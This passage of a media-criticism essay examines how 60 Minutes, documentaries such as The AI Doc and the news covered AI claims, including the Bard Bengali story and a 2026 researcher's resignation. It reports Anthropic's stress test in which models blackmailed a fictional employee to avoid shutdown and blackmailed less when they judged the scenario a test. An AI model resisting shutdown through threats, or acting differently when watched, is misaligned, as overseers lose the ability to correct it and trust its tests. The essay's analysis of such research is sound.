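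Other outlets then blurred who had said what. Quartz reported that Manyika had discussed how a system "taught itself Bengali". The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* and Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* both attributed Pelley's sentence to Pichai. CBS News' transcript may explain that mistake, because it prints narration without a speaker's name and this passage directly follows one of Pichai's answers. A report from Dhaka, Asia News Network's *Google's AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023), carried the claim in its headline and the experts' correction directly below.

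*The AI revolution*, CBS News' shorter article on the report, leaves out the Bengali claim. It also says that Bard runs on chips more than 100 times faster than the human brain, whereas the broadcast said more than 100,000 times. Neither version explains what the comparison measures.

### How much Bengali the model had read

PaLM's training data came to 780 billion tokens. Taking 0.026% of that gives:

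780,000,000,000 × 0.00026 = 202,800,000 tokens

The Daily Beast took a slightly lower figure, about 194 million, from the datasheet Google published with the model. It is probably lower because it excludes computer code, which made up 5% of the data. The remaining data came to 741 billion tokens, and 0.026% of that is about 193 million.

Bengali made up only about one in every 3,800 tokens, but that was still a lot of text. Even at an average of four tokens per word, the model would have been trained on about 50 million words of Bengali, as many as in 500 long novels.

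A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), researchers from Google and the University of Maryland, published an audit of this data, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They used software to label the language of each stretch of text. Where a stretch mixed English with another language, a second program searched it for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. They found 826,933 stretches in Bengali alone, each up to 2,048 tokens long, and 43,046 matching pairs of Bengali and English sentences.

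Such software makes mistakes, so the exact count is uncertain, but nearly all of those pairs would have to be errors for Pichai's 2022 statement to be true. The researchers concluded that none of the 44 languages they studied was "truly zero-shot" for translation, meaning that PaLM had seen some translated examples in every one.

They also tested PaLM's translation on 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia. They scored its translations into English with BLEU, the usual measure, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely the output matches a human translation. PaLM scored 30.8 on Bengali without examples and 35.4 after seeing five, compared with 44.9 and 47.2 on French. Its Bengali was therefore useful but well behind its French, and "all of Bengali" was an exaggeration.

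Manyika was right that a little prompting made a large difference. When the researchers asked PaLM for a translation into Bengali and labelled the language in English, it answered in the correct language only 66.5% of the time. Writing the label in Bengali raised this to 99.5%. Changing the label could not have taught PaLM Bengali, so the model must already have had considerable ability in the language.

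### What the critics and Google got right

Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her, made this point on Twitter. She cited the Bengali in PaLM's training data and wrote that a model trained on Bengali will "quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali" when someone prompts it in the language. She added that AI cannot speak well-formed languages it has "never had access to".

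In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model could translate Kalamang, a language unfamiliar to the model and with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Those materials, which the researchers put in the prompt, included a grammar book and a word list. To learn the language, the model still needed far more of it than a few questions would provide.

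Mitchell's argument was weaker when she called the broadcast "disinformation", because the word usually implies an intention to deceive. She also suspected that Google's executives "literally don't understand how it works", and if so, they may have believed what they said.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell hoped that a journalist would review the whole report as a case study in "how *not* to cover AI". The Bengali passage deserves that criticism, but a fair case study would also mention that Pelley revealed Bard had invented five books, and that Manyika told viewers "there's nobody there" behind a chatbot's apparent feelings.

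Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, questioned the phrase "all of Bengali". She asked what it meant and how anyone had tested it, which nobody on the programme had explained to viewers. *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* (Bjarnason, 2023) excerpts a blog post in which Bender wrote that "if you create ignorance about the training data", the system's performance will naturally look surprising. Viewers had no reason to look for the Bengali figure, but CBS could have found it, because Google itself had published it.

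Bender also objected to Pichai's answer when Pelley asked why Google had "turned it loose on society" without fully understanding it. Pichai replied that nobody fully understands the human mind either. AIwire reported that Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand", since companies do not release human minds as products. Pichai's comparison did not answer Pelley's question. Bender's charge that Pichai and *60 Minutes* were "working in concert" to promote hype, which Fox News quoted, is harder to support, because both can gain from an exciting story without planning it together.

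In Google's reply, spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM had no training in Bengali. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had not been trained to translate or answer questions and had learned those abilities "on its own". Post was right about the training, since Google gave the model only the task of predicting the next token and no translation exercises. But "on its own" leaves out the 43,046 sentence pairs in the training text, which had the same effect as translation exercises.

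In his reply, he also rejected Pelley's version of the claim, but he did not say that CBS had got it wrong. CBS did not comment on the record to BuzzFeed News. Its transcript page has an editor's note about matching the text to the video, but no correction about Bengali.

Pelley could have explained all of this in one more sentence, and the story would have been true and still surprising. He might have said that PaLM's training data included some Bengali among many other languages, and that its engineers had not expected it to translate so well.

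### What "emergent" means

Pelley introduced the Bengali example as a case of "emergent properties", which he called the most mysterious issue in the report. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, had defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Researchers look for such abilities by giving the same test to models of increasing size and checking whether the score stays near chance and then climbs.

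People on and around the programme used the word in several other ways. Post meant an ability that nobody had set as a training task. Pelley meant skills that systems unexpectedly teach themselves. Pichai offered "two views", that the algorithms only repeat what they have seen online, or that they show emergent properties such as creativity, reasoning and planning. Bender thought the term had become "the respectable way of saying AGI" (artificial general intelligence). None of the technical uses implies that a model can learn a language it has never read.

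Briakou and colleagues, who audited PaLM's data, also trained two small versions of the model, so we can check its translation against Wei's definition of an emergent ability. They grouped Bengali with other languages that were rare in the data. Given five examples, the model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored an average of 0.8 for translating this group into English. The model with eight billion scored 6.6, and the full PaLM, with 540 billion, scored 35.4. That looks like an emergent ability, but the small models also trained on much less text, so size may not explain the whole difference.

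Next the researchers removed the translated sentences from the small models' training data. For common languages such as French, the one-billion-parameter model then scored 7.4 points lower when translating into English without being given examples. The eight-billion-parameter model scored two or three points lower. These results partly support both Bender and Post, since the translations hidden in the data clearly helped, but the larger model depended on them less.

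Researchers also dispute whether emergent abilities appear as suddenly as the early graphs suggested. Later in April 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. A model's score can rise sharply while its abilities improve steadily if the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. For example, if a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is correct, a model with a 50% chance of getting each digit right will score about 3%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95% it will score 77%.

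This argument weakens the claim that such skills are mysterious more than the practical point that they can appear suddenly. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a model can become useful quite quickly even if its underlying skill grows smoothly. But someone who counts the correct digits has a better chance of seeing the change coming. Pelley was right that researchers did not fully understand how such skills arise, though the example he chose had a simpler explanation.

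Pelley used similar language elsewhere in the report. He said that soccer-playing robots had "learned the game by themselves", and then explained that engineers had used motion capture to teach the program to move like a human and had told the robots to score. He gave viewers enough information to understand what "by themselves" meant for the robots, but not enough to understand the similar claim about Bengali.

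### The Hinton interview and Gary Marcus's reply

Pelley interviewed Geoffrey Hinton for the edition of 8 October 2023. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus copied out CBS's transcript and added his own lines, as though he had been present. Marcus is hardly neutral. He says he and Hinton have disagreed for thirty years, and he has founded two AI companies. He had also appeared on *60 Minutes*, where he called chatbots' output "authoritative bullshit".

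He still agreed with much of what Hinton said about danger, including that nobody fully understands how neural networks do what they do and that nobody can guarantee safety. Several of his complaints are about Pelley's questions, and those are valid whichever scientist is right about AI.

Hinton said that AI systems have experiences "in the same sense as people do". Moments later he said they were probably not conscious, because they didn't have much self-awareness. Marcus called this a contradiction. The two statements may be compatible, since an animal could have experiences without thinking about itself, but Pelley moved on without asking, so viewers never learned what Hinton meant.

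Hinton also argued that chatbots may learn better than people, because they know more with about a trillion connections than a person does with 100 trillion. Marcus replied that connections in a chatbot and in a brain are too different to compare. Comparing how much chatbots and people have to read would have been even simpler. A person reading fast enough to finish PaLM's Bengali training text in 17 months would need more than 10,000 years to read all of its training data. A chatbot may therefore store knowledge very efficiently but learn far less from each sentence than a child does.

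To show that ChatGPT could reason, Hinton gave it a riddle about repainting rooms whose yellow paint would fade to white, and it answered well. Marcus complained that Pelley never mentioned the many published cases in which such systems had failed. One success shows that a system can sometimes solve such a problem, but not how often, especially when the guest picked the problem. Marcus also wanted Pelley to bring up Hinton's old prediction about radiologists when Hinton praised AI's reading of medical images.

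Marcus's angriest complaint is only partly right. In October, Pelley replayed the moment from April when Bard left him "rarely speechless" by continuing the six-word story "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn". Marcus accused him of failing to notice that the story was an old one, often attributed to Ernest Hemingway. Pelley had mentioned the attribution in April, but the October script and the updated 2024 version that CBS News published left it out. The six words were also the prompt, and Bard wrote the tale of a grieving stranger that followed. Marcus still had a point about originality, because the internet probably contains many continuations of such a famous story, and viewers in October had no way to know that.

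The two scientists also disagreed on matters that no follow-up question could have settled. Hinton said that systems like ChatGPT understand what they write, while Marcus said they produce "unreliable mimicry". Hinton argued from next-word prediction, and Marcus replied that with a large enough database you could look up the most similar sentence and copy what came next. That method would work for common sentences but fail on new ones, and Marcus conceded that language models do more than look things up. Pelley could at least have told viewers about the dispute. Instead he asked Hinton when he had realised that he was right about neural networks "and most everyone else was wrong".

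They also disagreed about the dangers of AI. Marcus worried much more about people misusing it than about machines wanting to take over, though he accepted that nobody could rule out a takeover.

By 2026 the evidence on reasoning had shifted sharply towards Hinton's view. In 2023 Marcus had doubted that AI could reliably reason about things it had not encountered before. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settled an open question, so the system could not have copied the answer from a database.

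Marcus's concern about reliability has held up better than his view of reasoning. When a computer checks every step, as it did with that proof, even many mistakes do no harm, because the checker rejects them. A person who asks a chatbot one question about a medicine usually has no such checker. The blunders Marcus listed, such as a claim that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks, show how chatbots performed in 2023 and are little evidence of how they perform today.

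AI drug design has also advanced since 2023, when Hinton said that AI was already designing drugs and Marcus replied that it had produced only candidates, none of them proven to work. In 2025 Insilico Medicine and its collaborators reported encouraging results from a 71-patient trial of rentosertib, a lung-disease drug they had developed with AI. This is stronger evidence than was available in 2023, but much larger trials are usually needed before doctors can rely on a drug. The dispute over whether AI systems have experiences has not changed, because neither a theorem nor a drug trial bears on it.

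### Demis Hassabis, April 2025

Pelley returned to Google DeepMind in April 2025 to interview Demis Hassabis. CBS's article on the segment, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, says AI systems surprise their makers because the programs "are sent out onto the internet for months to learn for ..." and can return with unexpected skills.

Staff train a model on computers in data centers, using text, images and other data they have gathered, much of it from the internet. People choose that data and can examine it, as the audit of PaLM showed. The article's paraphrase makes the model sound like an explorer coming home with new skills, beyond anyone's control. Hassabis's own words, which the article also quotes, are more accurate than the paraphrase. This time he mentioned the data, saying that what a system "picks up from the data" is part of its training, and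 that new capabilities can "emerge from that training situation".

Hassabis also acknowledged that AI systems could not yet come up with a new question or hypothesis, and described them as something like the average of human knowledge. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show whether that has changed, because people had posed the problem long before. Viewers can later check a specific limit like this, and few of Winfrey's guests named one.

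He was much more optimistic about medicine. According to the article, he believes the end of disease "could be within reach in the next decade". He said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might reduce this to months or weeks. But much of that time and money goes on testing drugs in people, which faster design does not replace. Curing every disease would also require understanding many that still puzzle doctors.

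Analytics India Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO says AI could end all diseases* kept the "could" in its headline, but its summary referred to "potentially eliminating all diseases within the next decade". This went further than Hassabis, who had said only that the goal was within reach. He also predicted "radical abundance", a phrase he repeated in an interview with Fortune (2026), where he spoke of a golden era of discovery in 10 or 15 years.

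### Anthropic's blackmail test, November 2025

Anderson Cooper's report on Anthropic aired in November 2025. In it, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued for heavier regulation of AI (Rogelberg, 2025, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). CBS News' article on the segment, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, describes an experiment in which the company's model, Claude, resorted to blackmail.

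Anthropic had given Claude the role of an assistant with access to a company's email. Claude learned from the messages that it was about to be shut down and that the one person who could prevent this had a damaging secret. It threatened to reveal the secret unless he cancelled the shutdown. The article identifies the company and the employee as fictional and calls the exercise an "extreme stress test" that was "designed to leave Claude with few options". That is far more context than Pelley gave about Bengali.

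*Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's own account from June 2025, includes details the article leaves out. The company tested 16 models from several developers and ran the scenario many times. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. These rates are more alarming than a single anecdote because they show that the result was not a fluke. Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no case of this behaviour in real use, which a worried viewer would want to know.

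In a further experiment, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It chose blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and about 7% of those where it said the situation was a test. CBS's article ends by reporting that Anthropic made changes and that Claude "no longer attempted blackmail" when the company tested it again. The changes may well have worked, but a model that recognises a test could also pass it without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

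The article's account of Claude's motives goes beyond the evidence in opposite directions. It says that Claude "has no thoughts or feelings", and then that researchers found patterns of activity inside it "they identified as panic". Researchers usually name such a pattern after the kind of text that triggers it, so the label is good evidence that the model represents the idea of panic, as another pattern represented the Golden Gate Bridge. The label does not show that the model feels panic, and no one has established that it feels nothing. Cooper would have served viewers better by saying that the researchers could detect the pattern but did not know whether the model experienced anything with it.

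The same article mentions that hackers used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. Anthropic believes China backed them. This real incident takes up one sentence of the article, while the staged blackmail takes up most of five paragraphs.

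## Documentaries that set catastrophe against utopia

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 104-minute documentary released in cinemas in March 2026, four months after Cooper's report, also features Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. Each was expecting his first child, and in the film an anxious Roher asks experts what kind of world his son will live in. "Apocaloptimist" is his word for someone who accepts that AI could do terrible harm but thinks people can still change the outcome.

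The team behind *The AI Doc* talked to far more people than a television crew usually can, holding preliminary interviews with about 140 and filming more than 40, according to Silverstein (2026) in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, an article for the Sundance festival, where the film premiered. Ted Tremper, the producer who recruited participants, said in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* that the transcripts ran to over 3,300 pages. Even if the film were all interviews, 40 people would get an average of 2.6 minutes each, so how the editors selected and ordered the footage mattered at least as much as who was interviewed.

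### From dread to hope and back

Zvi Mowshowitz gives the fullest account of that order in *Movie Review: The AI Doc*. He writes a newsletter about AI, takes the danger of extinction very seriously and admired the film.

| Part | Main speakers | Where it leaves Roher |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Roher and his wife, Caroline Lindy | In love, and frightened by what he hears about AI |
| Danger | Eliezer Yudkowsky; Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin; Jeffrey Ladish and Connor Leahy, who campaign on AI risk | Terrified that AI will kill everyone |
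| Promise | Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur; Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible; Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic | Told that there has never been a better time to have a child |
| Present harms | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, the journalist Karen Hao | Worried about deepfakes, inequality and jobs |
| The race | Harris, Leahy | Looking for a narrow path between full speed and a full stop |
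| Company heads | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | Without the reassurance he wanted |
| Ending | Roher | Urging viewers to act, after a false ending with hopeful babies |

The film turns from danger to promise when Lindy tells her husband, Roher, to go and find some hope. It appears to follow the order in which Roher learned things, but *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) notes that many clips in the later parts come from interviews viewers have already seen. Roher interviewed Bender for the film.

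In Art of the Cut's *The AI Doc*, the film's editors, Davis Coombe and Daysha Broadway, say they built it from a few large blocks and many smaller pieces. The frightening block was always near the beginning, but they kept rearranging the smaller pieces. They moved the news of the pregnancy later so that it would shock viewers. The company heads could have appeared throughout, but they agreed to take part so late that the editors saved them for the end, as a way of "putting some plot into this otherwise academic essay".

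Coombe also said that many of Roher's reaction shots come from other moments in the same interviews, and that the editors sometimes joined separate remarks into one. Both practices are common in documentaries, and he said most cuts within interviews join continuous speech. But a reaction from another moment can make a claim look more shocking or convincing than Roher found it at the time.

The film follows Roher as he changes his mind, so it needs at least two positions for him to move between. One group can terrify him and another can comfort him before he settles somewhere in the middle. A researcher who thinks that AI will spread slowly, or that extinction is unlikely but worth preparing for, gives him much less to react to. At one stage the filmmakers even planned an animated film within the film, showing one future in which humanity gets AI right and one in which it doesn't.

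Fatherhood makes the choice between those futures personal for Roher, and he asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now. Yudkowsky says he won't, the optimists say there is no better time, and Dario Amodei advises people to do whatever they would have done anyway. Altman says he isn't scared and is expecting a baby in March. These answers show how confident the speakers feel, but people have children for many reasons, so Altman's plans are very weak evidence about the safety of his company's products.

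Roher wanted to interview the heads of five companies and got three. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined. Silverstein wrote that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also declined, while Mowshowitz wrote that Musk agreed and then became too busy. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei compared AI to a train that isn't going to stop. The film's ending tries to overcome a similar fatalism by asking viewers to call their representatives and press for an international treaty.

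### Tristan Harris's several roles

Harris speaks in the part about danger and later describes the narrow path that the film adopts as its position. He also helped start the project. Daniel Kwan, one of the producers, recalled that Harris and Raskin contacted him and his colleague Jonathan Wang soon after ChatGPT came out. Kwan then sent Tremper Harris and Raskin's "AI Dilemma" talk. The two had been saying for years that AI needed its own version of *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war.

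Viewers who want to act after seeing the film can also end up with Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology. Its web page for them, *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide and seven principles, and invites them to join a "Human Movement". In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes that the organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, partly to coordinate messages among people worried about that risk. Harris is therefore not a neutral guide between the two camps, though this doesn't show that he is wrong.

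### Three disputed claims

Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, accuses the film of repeating three falsehoods. The first concerns the blackmail test. Roher asks whether anybody taught the model to blackmail, and Ladish replies that "it learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts to get the result.

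Anthropic's account supports part of what each of them said. The company did not tell the model to blackmail anyone, and instructing it not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail rarer but did not stop it. However, as CBS reported, the researchers had deliberately left the model few options. Ladish could have said that nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but that the researchers had worked hard to create a situation in which it would. His "on its own" is misleading in much the same way as Pelley's was about Bengali.

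The story changed again as people retold it. Broadway remembered an AI that blackmailed "its creator", and Silverstein wrote that an AI had blackmailed a CEO because it "feared" being replaced. In Anthropic's scenario the victim had not created the model, and the experiment did not test whether the model felt fear.

Weiss-Blatt also criticizes Leahy's remark that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. She calls it false because laws on discrimination, consumer protection, privacy and other matters already apply to AI. Those laws do apply, but they mostly govern how companies use AI, and Leahy was talking about developing it. The US Food and Drug Administration's Food Code, a model for state rules, requires a permit to open a food business. When the film came out, no federal law required a permit to train or release an AI model.

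By then, California had begun to require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the European Union had imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Leahy's comparison therefore holds for permission to sell in the United States, but it is close to meaningless as a claim about the total amount of regulation, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

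The third claim is Hao's warning that data centers could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt points out that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book *Empire of AI* that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. Weiss-Blatt also cites Maricopa County, Arizona, where data centers used 905 million gallons in a year, about 3% of what the county's golf courses used and, by her figure, 0.1% of the county's total.

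A county total is a poor test of a local shortage, though. City records from The Dalles, Oregon, show that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Weiss-Blatt also says that most of the water returns to its source unchanged, but Google's environmental reports show that the company consumes well over half of what it takes in, largely through evaporation. Hao's concern is reasonable for particular towns in dry places. But data centers can use a large share of a town's water without people running out, and the film needed to name a place where that was a real prospect.

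### Access without scrutiny

Of the 57 reviews of the film that Rotten Tomatoes collected, 86% were positive. In *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, Tallerico, a more favourable critic, accepted the film's premise that the way to improve the odds is for everyone to talk about AI more often.

Pulliam-Moore (2026) gave the film one of its harshest reviews in The Verge, *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists alike*. He granted that Roher had reached exactly the right people but complained that he barely used them. He thought the first half played like a long advertisement for the technology because the film pushed back so little against either camp. He also found the questions to Altman and Amodei shallow in light of their companies' dealings with the Pentagon, which were in the news when the film opened. That last complaint is a little unfair, as Pulliam-Moore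 partly admits, because those events happened after the interviews.

Roher missed some questions he could have asked at the time. Altman told him that OpenAI could make AI safe because it could use its lead over its rivals. Roher could have asked the obvious follow-up of how much of that lead Altman was prepared to give up for safety, and when. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI had a lead over Anthropic even then.

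Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Roher was right to stay friendly, because Roher didn't know enough to ask the hardest questions and people speak more earnestly when nobody is attacking them. This is a good argument for being gentle during the interview, but a weaker one for leaving the answers unchallenged afterwards, when the editors had years and dozens of experts who could have responded to Altman.

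In Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, Roher said that when you sit down with the executives, "they don't have clarity, they can't make you feel better". He came away from the interviews without reassurance, which tells viewers something about the people in charge, but less than an examination of their plans would have.

### The makers' defence

Roher and his producers call the film a "first date" with AI because they want it to make people who have avoided the subject want to learn more. Wang said in Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc* that asking whether AI is good or bad is flawed because AI is both, and that the real problem is the race to release it. The technology was changing so fast that the team focused on incentives and beliefs, which they expected to stay relevant for longer. They cut a scene of Roher trying out an image generator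 because almost everyone had used one by the end of the edit.

Tremper asked each interviewee how the team could ruin a documentary about AI. Some feared a film about killer robots. Others said it would fail if it ignored the view that AI is mostly hype intended to raise share prices. As evidence that the finished film works for beginners, Tremper cites his 78-year-old father, who had never owned a laptop but could explain afterwards how the technology works. Kwan mentions a teenager in Salt Lake City who began to question his heavy use of ChatGPT. These anecdotes come from the filmmakers, but they suggest that the film reached at least some people whom a more technical one would have lost.

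A film for beginners has to leave a lot out, but it can do so without misleading them. They could follow an accurate account of the blackmail test as easily as the one Ladish gave. The better argument for the makers is that too many qualifications would make viewers miss the larger point about companies racing one another.

On 8 October 2026 Roher and Harris discussed the film again in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). Roher said he was still "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life. Harris compared AI development to an arms race and argued that it will change once the competitors fear a loss for everyone more than they fear losing to each other. This helps explain why he values a film that makes an audience feel the same thing at the same time. But his plan depends on the shared fear being justified, and therefore on the accuracy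 of the claims that produce it.

Few people saw the film in cinemas. It took $1.3 million, which at around $13 a ticket means about 100,000 viewers, or 1% of the audience for *60 Minutes* on 4 October. Streaming may have brought it a larger audience. Center for Humane Technology announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (September 2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it, though that is the number with access rather than the number who have watched.

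### What balance would mean

Weiss-Blatt accuses *The AI Doc* of false balance because it puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, alongside Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt describes as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. Her comparison is selective, because the film also features Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for his work on neural networks and is among the scientists who warn of catastrophe. False balance is easiest to recognise when the evidence has settled a question, as it has on whether smoking causes cancer. Experts have not settled how likely an AI catastrophe is, and surveys of AI researchers find a wide range of estimates.

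A film can give two sides equal time and still misrepresent the spread of opinion by showing only its extremes. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Ten say it is almost zero, 80 give figures between 1% and 20%, and ten say it is almost certain. If a director interviews five people from each extreme, viewers may well conclude that the field is evenly split between them, even though 80 of the researchers belong to neither side. Experiments on other scientific subjects have found that this kind of presentation can distort what audiences think experts believe.

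Leaving out the middle also means that neither camp faces its best opponents. Mowshowitz observed that the optimists in the film rely almost entirely on the argument that technology has been good for people before, so it will be again. He thinks better arguments exist for humanity's chances, but nobody in the film makes them. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* similarly found that the case for AI came from untrustworthy sources and the case against it was too thin. A researcher who accepts that AI could escape control but expects people to notice and correct the problem in time would have tested Yudkowsky's argument far better than Diamandis did.

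Verdon praised the film as fairly balanced, and Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute recommended it. Their approval is good evidence that Roher represented both camps faithfully, but it isn't evidence of how well he represented people who belong to neither.

Bender rejects both the catastrophic and the utopian predictions. Both camps assume that AI will soon be enormously powerful and disagree about what happens next, but she and Muldowney regard that future technology as imaginary and call the film hype "of the doomer-booster variety". Roher puts Bender and Gebru in the part about present harms, where viewers can easily mistake their objection to both camps for a few more worries about AI. Mowshowitz took it roughly that way, summing up this part as deepfakes, inequality, water and "various boogeymen". In Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, the reviewer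 found Gebru's view only briefly sketched and wanted to hear more from her.

Bender's view that powerful AI is imaginary has become much harder to defend since OpenAI's system settled the Navier–Stokes question. But she and Muldowney are right to complain that the film uses one word for image generators, chatbots and systems that don't exist yet. They also note that the film doesn't challenge an interviewee who says AI can uncover the patterns of "the entire universe and everything in it", a claim nobody could test.

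The film would be better balanced if, for each important claim, the director found the person best placed to dispute it and told viewers roughly how common the view is among people who study the question. Economists could answer Diamandis on past technologies, and an engineer could respond to Altman on testing. The film would lose its simple shift from terror to hope, and might need a different story to hold it together.

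### Other ways to make the film

Stories of anxious fathers are now common enough to be mocked. *9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026* (anlen and Cizek, 2026), a column in *Documentary* magazine, lists a first-time dad's existential musings as the fifth warning sign. Others include a regretful former tech giant, a cast made up mostly of white men who all know each other, and someone saying every five minutes that the genie is out of the bottle. The columnists name no film and admit that they have only read about some of the documentaries.

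*The AI Doc* clearly fits the fifth sign but avoids others. Its interviewees include Bender, Gebru, Hao and the researcher Deborah Raji. Tremper said in Info-Tech Research Group's *The Most Insidious AI Narrative* that the film labels any AI-generated images, and most of its illustrations are handmade stop-motion animation. A film can use a familiar device and still be accurate, so the list is most useful as a prompt to look more closely.

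Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which opened at Sundance a day before *The AI Doc*, traces AI back through the history of statistics to eugenics, the movement to control human breeding. Veatch used archive film and interviews with about three dozen experts instead of staging a debate. Muldowney and Bender much prefer her film, though Bender also appears in it. The historical approach gives critics such as Bender room to explain themselves. Viewers can learn from it where the builders' ambitions came from, but not whether a present system works, because a method with an ugly history may still produce correct answers.

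*A.I. Revolution*, a 2024 episode of PBS's science series *NOVA*, was meant to play down existential threat. Its correspondent, Miles O'Brien, who lost an arm in an accident, looked at uses of AI such as controlling a prosthetic limb and detecting cancer. Viewers can judge these demonstrations more easily than predictions about the end of the world, but the demonstrations are not evidence about whether future systems will stay under control.

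Adam Bhala Lough took a more unusual approach in *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, which reached a few cinemas in 2026. Altman would not give him an interview, so Lough had a chatbot made to imitate Altman and took it home. The chatbot's output is not evidence of what Altman thinks, but the film shows someone living with the technology for a while, including its glitches, which interviews with 40 experts can't do.

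Nick Holt's British documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* screened at the Tribeca festival in June 2026. Weitzman (2026), in *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*, found it ominous but enlightening and warned readers not to trust the title. With that ironic title, Holt mocks the reassuring view of AI before anyone can argue for it.

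## How one researcher's warning reached the networks in September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Within a day he had reached a much larger audience than *The AI Doc*, which took years to make and reached few people in cinemas. Six days after his announcement, ABC and NBC led their evening news with AI.

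### From a resignation to the evening news

The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about Coxon just before 8 p.m. New York time, and he posted his warning within 20 minutes, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative site that regards the affair as an organised campaign. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

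Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him within hours. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", in a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for getting it to pursue the goals people intend. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, added that the company's more senior people were generally more worried. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported both the resignation and Hubinger's agreement by early morning in Europe.

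Television coverage followed on 9 September. Coxon spoke to Anderson Cooper on CNN and to Bret Baier on Fox News. *PBS News Hour* interviewed the Wall Street Journal reporter who had spoken to Coxon, and the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure.

Politicians also responded quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, called their reaction bipartisan and quoted Republican senator Ted Cruz, who found the risk "scary as hell". But The Daily Wire cites a count of 22 governors and members of Congress who answered Coxon with calls for regulation, only three of them Republicans. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

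Over the following weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. On Sunday President Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, as PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported. On Monday 14 September he wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" on his Truth Social network, in a post that RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes. He described the hoax as the idea that AI would destroy the world and that robots would march into cities.

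David Muir opened ABC's newscast that evening with Trump's response, according to Bonilla. A story about what AI researchers privately believe had become an argument between the president and the heads of AI companies, a much more familiar kind of political news. Trump's word, "hoax," implies deliberate deception, which conflicts with the best-supported part of Coxon's account. Several Anthropic researchers had by then said publicly that they held the belief Coxon described, although they could still be wrong about the danger.

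### Why this warning spread

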